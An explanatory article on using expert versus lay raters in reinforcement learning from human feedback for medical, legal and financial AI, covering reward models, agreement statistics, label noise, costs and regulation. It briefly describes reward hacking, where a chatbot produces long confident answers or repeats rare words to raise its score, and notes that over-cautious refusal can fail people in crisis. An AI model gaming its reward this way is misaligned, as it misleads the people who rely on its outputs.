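# Expert feedback in reinforcement learning for medicine, law, finance and driving

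## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and where do experts enter it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements as a number, and training then adjusts the system to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games, then to summarising text. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

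Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so training can reward correct answers directly. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as a separate technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Programs can check few answers in medicine, law or finance, and none can confirm, for example, that a reply to a worried patient was sound. Training in these fields still relies on human judgement, so the choice of raters matters. Here, an expert is a rater with training or a licence in the field, such as a doctor or lawyer, and a non-expert is a rater with neither, such as a crowd worker or ordinary user.

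### The training loop

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a medical chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot starts as a language model that can answer questions, usually because its developers trained it to imitate good answers written by people.

The first step is sampling. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Answer A warns that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B is friendly and fluent, but it recommends an ordinary dose of ibuprofen with food, which could put the patient in hospital.

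Next, a rater reads both answers and picks A. That choice is one label, called a pairwise preference. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sped up this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A preference is only relative, so the chosen answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out. If both answers had recommended ibuprofen, the rater would still have picked one, and training would have pushed the chatbot towards the better of two dangerous replies.

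The labels then go into fitting a reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model altered to give a single number for any question and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. Only the gap between them counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 82%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

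loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.20 for the rater who chose A. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would be 1.70, and the fitting would strongly raise B's reward relative to A's.

The formula allows for error, since at a gap of 1.5 it predicts that 18% of raters will pick B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats Bradley-Terry as a model of the answers a noisy or unreliable labeller gives. But the formula assumes that raters share one reward and make random mistakes in judging it. That assumption fails when two doctors have different standards, or when a crowd shares a mistaken belief about painkillers. If the crowd's labels are wrong, a reward model fitted to them will reward wrong answers.

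In the last step, the chatbot, called the policy in technical papers, answers new questions. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters don't read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. What a rater noticed about warfarin affects the chatbot only if the reward model's scores reflect it.

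The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the rater, and hard optimisation exposes its flaws. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that help nobody, and of rare words that a chatbot repeats because they happen to raise the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

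The average of this logarithm over many answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its original behavior. If training has made answer A twenty times as likely, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the reward falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model but does not correct the model.

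### Other kinds of feedback

Raters can also score each answer on its own, say from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two. Developers can turn these scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer with a lower one, but this discards the size of the difference.

A rubric is a list of written, weighted criteria, and it lets a developer put the reasons for a judgement into the reward. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, a medical project at Xunfei Healthcare, sorted their criteria into three groups. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness, and their weights add up to 1. Excellence criteria, such as empathy, earn a small bonus. Safety criteria work as a veto:

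reward = (proficiency + bonus, up to a cap slightly above 1) − penalty × number of safety violations

The penalty is at least as large as the cap. If both are 1.2, an answer that met every other criterion but recommended ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin would earn at most zero. Geng and colleagues chose this design because a rubric that merely deducts points allows training to trade safety for helpfulness.

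In step-by-step feedback, the rater marks each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a process reward model is trained to predict those marks. This catches errors that a single score for the final answer would miss, such as when a chatbot rightly warns against ibuprofen but its reasoning misidentifies warfarin as another painkiller.

Raters can also correct an answer by rewriting it. The corrected text can serve as an example to imitate, or as the preferred answer in a pair, with the original as the rejected one. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) built similar pairs without hiring clinicians. It used real doctors' replies from a collection of medical dialogues as the preferred answers, and had a language model write the rejected ones under instructions to respond as a non-expert and avoid detailed diagnosis. This produced roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs cheaply. However, no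 doctor compared the two answers, so a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising how doctors write, whether or not it can distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice.

Safety drivers give feedback to self-driving cars by taking the wheel. The takeover marks what the car was doing at that moment as a possible problem, and the driver's steering and braking show an alternative.

Two newer algorithms use this feedback differently from the loop above. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one question, scores each with a reward model or a rubric, and shifts the chatbot towards the answers that score above the group's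 average.

### Where an expert can enter

Experts can write the instructions or rubric, label outputs, adjudicate disputed labels, and test the finished model. These tasks differ a good deal in cost and in how many answers they affect. A label covers one answer or one pair, while a sentence in a rubric can apply to thousands of answers that the expert never sees.

*ProMedical* combines expert and machine work. Experts wrote the instructions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used to draft a rubric for each medical question. Medical professionals corrected the drafts in batches of 500, and the corrected versions went back to Gemini as examples, until 96.4% of drafts passed expert review. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then marked the training answers against the rubrics, and it agreed with human experts 93.2% of the time. The training set has about 50,000 items. Geng and colleagues fairly describe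 its rubrics as physician-derived, although a machine gave most of the individual marks.

Adjudication resolves disagreements between the first raters. If one doctor passes an answer about warfarin and another fails it, a third, often more senior, reads the case and decides which label to keep. Geng and colleagues use the word more loosely, to describe how licensed physicians marked all 795 items of their test set double-blind.

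That last task is part of testing, which is easy to confuse with training because the same people may do both using the same forms. Labels used in testing measure the model but, unlike those used in training, don't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used one team of about 40 screened contractors for both. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. As a check, the researchers also hired people who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team.

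Much of the published evidence on experts comes from testing models rather than training them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses, but did not train a chatbot on the scores. Such a study can show that experts catch errors in finished answers, but not that training on their labels would remove those errors. For that to happen, the reward model would have to learn to recognise the errors the experts saw, and the chatbot would have to change accordingly. *ProMedical* goes further than most studies by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, and reports gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance. However, the test items came from the same rubric-writing process as the training items, so the gains show progress towards the project's own standard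 and do not establish whether patients would be safer.

### Measuring the quality of labels

Reliability is how much raters agree with one another, or with themselves when they rate the same item again. Validity is how well their labels reflect what matters, such as safety or a correct diagnosis.

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but part of that agreement is luck. Take two doctors who each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

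| | Second doctor passes | Second doctor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor passes | 70 | 10 |
| First doctor fails | 10 | 10 |

Each doctor passes 80% of the answers, and they agree on 80 out of 100. Now suppose they had handed out the same numbers of passes and fails at random. Both would pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance alone would give 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

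kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety work. Here, the second doctor failed only 10 of the 20 answers that the first doctor failed.

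Raw agreement percentages from RLHF projects should also be corrected for chance. Ouyang and colleagues describe their agreement rates as quite high, at 72.6% among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% among newcomers. If each comparison is a two-way choice with no ties, chance agreement is about 50%, and 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. Disagreement among raters also roughly limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. In the same project, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with each other.

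Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements on a graded scale less than large ones. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and anything below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues reached −0.203 on whether a chatbot had stated its limits properly, because they consistently applied different standards.

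The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters and random error. On the scale that Jafari and colleagues use, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent. Their psychiatrists had an overall ICC of 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the chatbot responses. The ICC for the average of all three psychiatrists' scores was 0.525, so a published ICC is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes one rater or the average of a panel. Jafari and colleagues also cite a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of the methods sections reported no agreement statistics.

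None of these numbers measures validity. Two crowd workers who like short, cheerful answers could agree on every pair and choose the ibuprofen answer each time. Checking validity takes evidence from outside the rating exercise, such as a reference work on drug interactions, a later diagnosis, a court's ruling or a crash record. When that evidence arrives late or never, as it often does, expert agreement has to be used instead. The physicians who marked the *ProMedical* test set reached a very high weighted kappa of 0.88, which is good evidence that they applied the rubric in the same way but much weaker evidence that the rubric was right.

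## Why should the cost of a mistake decide who gives the feedback?

A doctor's label costs far more than a crowd worker's, so a developer needs a reason to pay for it. There are four arguments for using experts. First, mistakes in fields such as medicine are harmful, and one kind of error does more harm than the opposite kind. Second, only trained people can spot some of these mistakes. Third, the real-world results of an answer arrive too late, or are too mixed up with the effects of other causes, to correct the training. Fourth, someone accountable should vouch for the standard that the system learns. These arguments rest on different premises and fail in different cases.

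### Mistakes are costly and lopsided

The argument for using experts where mistakes do the most harm assumes that a wrong label can lead to a wrong answer that somebody acts on, that the resulting harm is large, and that experts give fewer wrong labels. Ordinary RLHF ignores how large the harm is. The formula used to train the reward model, −log P, depends only on the gap between the rewards of the two answers. If the gap is the same, a wrong label on two birthday greetings counts as much as a wrong label on two answers about warfarin. A developer who wants to account for the difference in harm must do so separately, for example by choosing who labels which pairs.

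A short calculation shows when an expert label is worth its price. Suppose a non-expert label costs c₁ and is wrong with probability e₁, while an expert label costs c₂ and is wrong with probability e₂. A wrong label spoils N later uses of the system on average, each at a loss of L dollars. The expected total costs are:

non-expert: c₁ + e₁ × L × N

expert: c₂ + e₂ × L × N

The expert is the cheaper choice overall when the second total is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

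(e₁ − e₂) × L × N > c₂ − c₁

The developer should pay for an expert label when it would prevent losses greater than its extra price over a non-expert label. Those losses equal the fall in the error rate times the loss per error times the number of uses affected. The two cases below use invented figures, with a non-expert label costing $1 and an expert label costing $31.

| | Which email declines an invitation more politely? | Which answer gives a safe drug dose? |
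|---|---|---|
| Non-expert error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Expert error rate | 15% | 5% |
| Loss per affected use | $0.10 | $20,000 |
| Uses affected by a wrong label | 200 | 2 |
| Expected saving from the expert | $1 | $10,000 |
| Extra price of the expert | $30 | $30 |

Paying the extra $30 for the email label is not worthwhile, even though that label affects a hundred times as many uses as the dose label. Paying it for the dose label would be worthwhile even if a wrong label had only a 1-in-160 chance of spoiling a single use.

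N is the hardest figure to estimate. Each label is one of thousands used in the fitting, so a single wrong label may not change any answers, but the same mistake repeated over many similar pairs can change every answer on a subject. A sentence in a rubric usually has a much larger N than a single label, so a developer who has only a few hours of a specialist's time should generally use them on the rubric.

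The direction of a mistake matters as well as its size. Accepting a dangerous painkiller can put a patient in hospital, while rejecting a safe one may lead only to a phone call to a pharmacist. Suppose the losses are $20,000 and $20, and half of the answers are dangerous. One rater accepts 20% of the dangerous answers and rejects 10% of the safe ones. A more cautious rater accepts 5% of the dangerous answers and rejects 30% of the safe ones. The cautious rater is less accurate, at 82.5% against 85%, but the expected loss per answer falls from about $2,000 to about $500. Caution can also do harm. In mental health, Jafari and colleagues point out that a chatbot that refuses to engage with someone in crisis may fail to pass on help the person urgently needs. Setting the loss for each kind of mistake takes knowledge of the field, even if someone else does the labelling.

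However, high stakes alone do not justify using an expert. The rule multiplies three quantities, and if the expert is no more accurate than the crowd worker, the product is zero whatever the loss. Some disastrous answers are also obvious. Anyone can reject a chatbot's advice to drink bleach, so a $1 label is enough. A separate safeguard, such as software that checks every prescription for interactions, can also catch errors before they reach a patient, which makes N very small. High stakes therefore justify an expert only if experts see mistakes that other people miss.

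### Only trained people can see some mistakes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgements made under time pressure and particular instructions, and that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A similar concern appears in a discussion paper on generative AI published in August 2026 by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), tools for patients may need stronger controls than tools for clinicians, because people with limited knowledge of the field are worse at recognising errors. How often non-experts miss errors has to be measured, but the kind of error matters too, because training copes far better with random mistakes than with mistakes that many raters share.

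Take random mistakes first. Suppose 90% of careful, well-informed raters would prefer answer A to answer B, so the true preference p is 0.9. Now let each label flip with probability e for reasons that have nothing to do with the answers, such as tiredness or a slip of the mouse. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A that did not flip or a real vote for B that did:

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

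With e at 0.2, the observed preference is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Answer A loses more than half of its lead but stays ahead. Subtracting one half from each side of the formula shows why:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

The factor (1 − 2e) is positive whenever the flip rate e is below one half, so the better answer still gets the higher reward. With noisy labels, though, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be equally sure which of two closely matched answers is better. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

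Experiments are broadly consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped chosen and rejected answers at random and found that the reward models' confidence fell towards 0.5. Their accuracy fell much less, because a reward model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the better answer a probability above 0.5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 72.2% with three quarters replaced, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced. About half of random labels are correct by luck, so replacing a quarter of the labels flips only about an eighth of them.

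In that experiment, the noise hurt performance less on safety comparisons than on difficult conversations. This is weak evidence that inexpensive labels are enough for safety, because RewardBench's safety items mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Most adults can judge that, but they may not be able to judge a drug dose.

The evidence on how much label noise hurts training is mixed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same scaling trend with 33.6% of 300,000 labels flipped as with clean labels, although the theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) found that trained models won fewer comparisons as the noise rose, and Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even a little random noise badly damaged reward models.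 Real mistakes are also more common on close pairs than on clear-cut ones, a pattern the *Adaptive Margin* experiments simulated in one version. A single flip rate for a whole dataset therefore understates how often labels are wrong on its hardest pairs.

Some mistakes that look systematic behave like noise. Suppose raters wrongly reject the better answer 30% of the time when it comes first on the screen and 10% of the time when it comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for fitting a reward model, such unequal error rates are equivalent to a single average rate, which is 20% here if the better answer comes first half the time. The bias cancels across pairs because an answer's position is unrelated to its medical content.

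Mistakes about the subject do not cancel out when most labellers share them. If most crowd workers believe that ibuprofen is harmless when taken with food, the error rate on the warfarin pair might be 0.7. The same formula then gives an observed preference of (1 − 1.4) × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.34, and the reward gap becomes ln(0.34/0.66) = −0.66. Because the gap is now negative, training favours the dangerous answer. More labels from the same crowd would make the estimate of this wrong value more precise, but would not correct it.

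Majority voting, the usual remedy for unreliable raters, has the same weakness. The table shows the chance that a majority is right if the raters judge independently.

| Number of raters | Each rater is right 70% of the time | Each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Overall accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on specialist pairs. Suppose crowd workers are right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 40% of specialist ones, and specialist pairs make up 5% of the dataset. With one label per pair, overall accuracy is 87.5%. Taking the majority of nine votes per pair raises it to about 96%, but accuracy on the specialist pairs falls from 40% to 27%.

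The voting table also shows that nine non-experts who are each right 70% of the time do better together than one expert who is right 85% of the time, and they may cost less. A fair use of the break-even rule therefore compares the expert with the best alternative the same money could buy. In the email example, nine non-experts at $1 each would be right 98% of the time, against 85% for the $31 expert. In the drug-dose example, nine votes would cut the non-expert error rate from 30% to 10%. The expected saving from using the expert would fall from $10,000 to $2,000, still far more than the extra $22 the expert would cost. If each non-expert were wrong 60% of the time because of a shared belief, voting would raise the error rate to 73%, and the expected saving from using the expert would be about $27,000.

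Experts can still share mistakes. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and a large panel of them would have confidently outvoted anyone who suspected the bacterium that causes many ulcers. Experts can also differ consistently from one another, as the three psychiatrists in the mental health study did. Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger panel would resolve such differences.

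A rater does not always need a licence to spot a specialist error. A crowd worker who looks up warfarin in a drug-interaction checker may well spot the problem with ibuprofen. If looking things up raises raters' accuracy on these pairs from 40% to 70%, voting starts to improve accuracy rather than reduce it. The case for experts is stronger when the missing knowledge is hard to write down, or when a non-expert would not realise there was anything to look up.

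A developer can also mix sources of labels within one dataset. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every pair and fitted a reward model to the labels. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. Weak agreement suggested that GPT-4o might have made a mistake, so humans labelled pairs with weak agreement. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy against human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. Assigning the same number of human labels to random pairs produced little improvement.

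The corrected pairs also needed extra weight. Xu and colleagues repeated each one several times in the training data and left out some of the doubtful machine labels. Without these two measures, five rounds of human correction raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% with them. A few expert labels could likewise have little effect among thousands of cheaper ones.

These results support using expert time selectively, but the test data were general conversations and summaries, with ordinary human preferences as the standard. The method also depends on mistakes being inconsistent with the other labels. If GPT-4o made the same mistake on every question about painkillers, the reward model would learn it and its scores would strongly match the wrong labels, so those pairs would probably never reach an expert. In high-stakes work, a developer would need to send some pairs to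 experts because of their subject, even when the scores match the labels.

### Outcomes arrive too late

The third argument for experts starts from the fact that a medical chatbot cannot easily learn from whether patients recovered, the way a chess program learns from whether it won. If it could, nobody would need to ask a doctor which answer looked better. Jafari and colleagues describe the problem in mental health, where the consequences of a response unfold over months or years and the same response may help one person and harm another. A developer who waited for results would be training the current system on the effects of one replaced long ago.

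Serious harm is also rare, which makes it hard to measure. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the rate of serious bleeding among its users from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 patients on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the result would not show which answers caused the bleeding, since some patients would have taken ibuprofen before asking and others would have ignored the advice. Financial advice has a similar problem, because reckless advice can make money in a rising market. Learning from outcomes also means letting the harm happen first, whereas an expert can reject a dangerous answer before any patient sees it.

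If outcomes are too slow and noisy to train a machine, experts may struggle to learn from them too. A psychiatrist who rarely learns what happened to former patients has little chance to correct a mistaken habit. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, so a clinical licence does not guarantee accurate predictions.

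However, experts do not have to rely on their own cases. Pharmacologists have studied how warfarin interacts with other drugs across many patients, and a newly qualified doctor can apply that knowledge without having seen a bleed. The third argument is therefore strongest where a profession has tested its beliefs against outcomes rather than relying on unchecked experience. Tested knowledge is also the easiest kind to put into a rubric, which leaves the individual expert with the harder work of deciding how it applies to an unusual patient.

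Regulators are considering ways to use late outcomes as well as early judgement. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), a medical device specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make such trades. The monitoring options she lists include repeating standard tests and having clinicians review a sample of the device's outputs. Clinician review is itself expert judgement, so even this plan would not rely on outcomes alone. Outcomes could still show whether the clinicians' judgement was reliable enough to use in training.

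### Someone should answer for the standard

The fourth argument is about responsibility, and it could hold even if experts and non-experts gave identical labels. Training applies a standard of good practice to every answer a system gives. The premise is that a standard for medical or legal advice should come from identifiable people who are qualified to set it and face consequences for setting it badly. Unlike a licensed doctor, who answers to a professional regulator, an anonymous crowd worker usually answers to nobody. If a patient is harmed, an investigator should be able to find out who decided that this kind of answer was acceptable, and why.

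It would be unfair to punish a doctor for a chatbot's bad reply to a patient when her label was one of thousands that shaped the reply and she never saw it. Her licence could also make the product seem more trustworthy than her small part in it justifies. It makes more sense to hold responsible the person who approves the rubric and the company that decides to release the system.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates data labelling but does not mention the qualifications of the people who do it. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for assessing people's creditworthiness. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires suitable management of training, validation and test data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning". Companies must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently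 representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A company could argue that only doctors can make medical labels sufficiently free of errors, but it would be inferring this from the general standard.

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It does not cover the human feedback used to train them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. The article requires the necessary "competence, training and authority" only where two people must confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems, and that rule has exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use any high-risk system to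 assign oversight to people with those qualities, but it also applies only to systems in use, not to training labels.

Companies also have time to prepare. Article 14 of the Act takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the FDA comes closer to asking who labels the training and test data. Where clinicians' judgements define the right answer, it asks companies to report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, how much their judgements varied and how the company settled disagreements. For other labelling, it asks companies to describe the labellers' expertise and instructions, and to provide a plan for dealing with wrong labels. It also recommends that labellers work without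 seeing one another's decisions.

The draft requests this information but sets no minimum qualification. A company could disclose that crowd workers had labelled its training data and defend that choice to the agency's reviewers. The draft is also non-binding. Its examples, such as classifying a disease or outlining a region on a scan, differ considerably from choosing between two chatbot replies. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finalising the draft a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

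In older final guidance, from 2022, the FDA covers software that helps radiologists find abnormalities on scans. It asks companies to describe the clinicians who establish the correct reading of each test scan, including their number, qualifications and experience, and how the company combines their views. The FDA also says that these clinicians should not be the ones tested on their performance with the software. That is sensible advice for any study of expert judgement, but the guidance is non-binding and concerns testing, not training labels.

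FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, comes closest to making the seriousness of a mistake the deciding factor. It grades a device by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Manufacturers could have to provide more evidence for devices with higher grades, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper does not say how much evidence each level would need or which chatbots count as medical devices. FDA's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

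Many medical products run on a general-purpose model from another company. Covington reports that, under the discussion paper, the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product. The company that built the model could voluntarily give the FDA information about it. A manufacturer might therefore have to show that its chatbot handles warfarin safely without knowing who labelled the answers used to train the underlying model.

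## What do experts notice that other raters miss?

Much of the case for paying experts rests on the claim that people without training approve of wrong answers about a drug, a lease or an investment because they cannot see the mistake. Researchers have tested parts of this claim in medicine, law and finance. They usually measured how much readers trusted the advice, and only some also checked whether the advice was good.

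### Wrong answers that readers accept

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which used 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to the public. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answered the same questions, and four doctors marked its answers for accuracy. Based on these marks, 56% of the answers fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group, where most of the doctors had typically marked the answer "maybe" or worse. The researchers then asked 96 members of the public to judge ten answers each, without telling them who had written each one.

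| Readers' average judgement | Inaccurate AI answers | Accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 87% | 95% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.26 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 4.58 | 3.97 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity and trust. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' on both measures.

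These judgements are close to useless as pass/fail labels. The readers passed 95% of the accurate AI answers but also 87% of the inaccurate ones, so they would have been right 54% of the time on an even mix of the two. Majority voting would not help, because most readers pass the inaccurate answers too. A developer could compare pass rates instead, but would need about 200 readers per answer to have an 80% chance of telling a 95% pass rate from an 87% one at the usual 5% significance level.

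One HealthTap question shows why the errors are hard to see. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". That sounds like sensible caution to a reader who doesn't know what causes the condition.

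The study's standard of accuracy is flawed, though, because the doctors who sorted GPT-3's answers knew that a machine had written them. Six other doctors, who marked GPT-3's and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable, in which case the public was right to pass them. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is now very old. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The title fits the ratings, but "low accuracy" relies on the first doctors' marks being right.

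In law, the evidence is more about what persuades people than about error. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. Three lawyers and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. With the author hidden, 50 people gave GPT-4o's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A new group of 78 gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. Another 110 people tried to identify the author and did a little better than chance, with a 59% probability of ranking a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one by GPT-4o.

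The preference for GPT-4o disappeared among 50 people who knew who had written each answer. People tend to say they want a professional. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 76% of users preferred to take such questions to a human therapist and about 16% preferred a language model. Preferring professionals is little help to raters in RLHF, where both answers normally come from the same model.

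Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, but their published examples suggest what a trained reader would notice. One person asked about a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted the name and explained that the section forbids obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of local traffic orders, and advised on that. In another case, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a coloured metal fence. GPT-4o recommended complying, while the lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or stands in a protected area.

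The traffic question contained a mistake, which is a common problem when users judge answers to their own questions. Someone who holds a false belief is less likely to notice when an answer fails to correct it. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tests language models on cancer patients' questions that contain false assumptions. In a preliminary exercise, three oncologists rated human and AI answers to 25 real questions, scoring both the whole answers and their 648 individual paragraphs of advice. An oncologist who gave a paragraph a low mark could also say what kind of harm it might do, which a patient's overall score could not show.

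Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, measured the quality of financial advice as well as users' opinions of it. They asked 64 people to play investors, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. Each participant discussed four stocks with an AI adviser, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and then ranked the stocks. A financial expert had scored the stocks by how well they met the investor's three preferences. The researchers judged an adviser by the correlation between the participants' rankings and the expert's, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

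The paper's most quoted result compares advisers with two personalities. Participants were keener to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.005), although the extroverted adviser left them with worse rankings (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26). The abstract says they were also more satisfied with the extroverted adviser, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.179). There are only 24 ways to order four stocks, and random orderings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.58. With about 30 participants, chance alone could easily produce the 0.14 gap in ranking quality.

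Another comparison from the same experiment is less striking but more reliable. The correlation was 0.11 with an adviser that knew nothing about the investor and 0.48 with one that had correctly learned most of the investor's preferences, a significant improvement. Participants' ratings changed little. Satisfaction rose from 5.43 to 5.81 and trust in the adviser's competence from 5.81 to 5.86, and none of the seven ratings changed significantly at the 5% level. All seven rose slightly, though, so participants may have sensed some of the improvement. When the adviser had misunderstood the investor, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to favour the wrong stocks.

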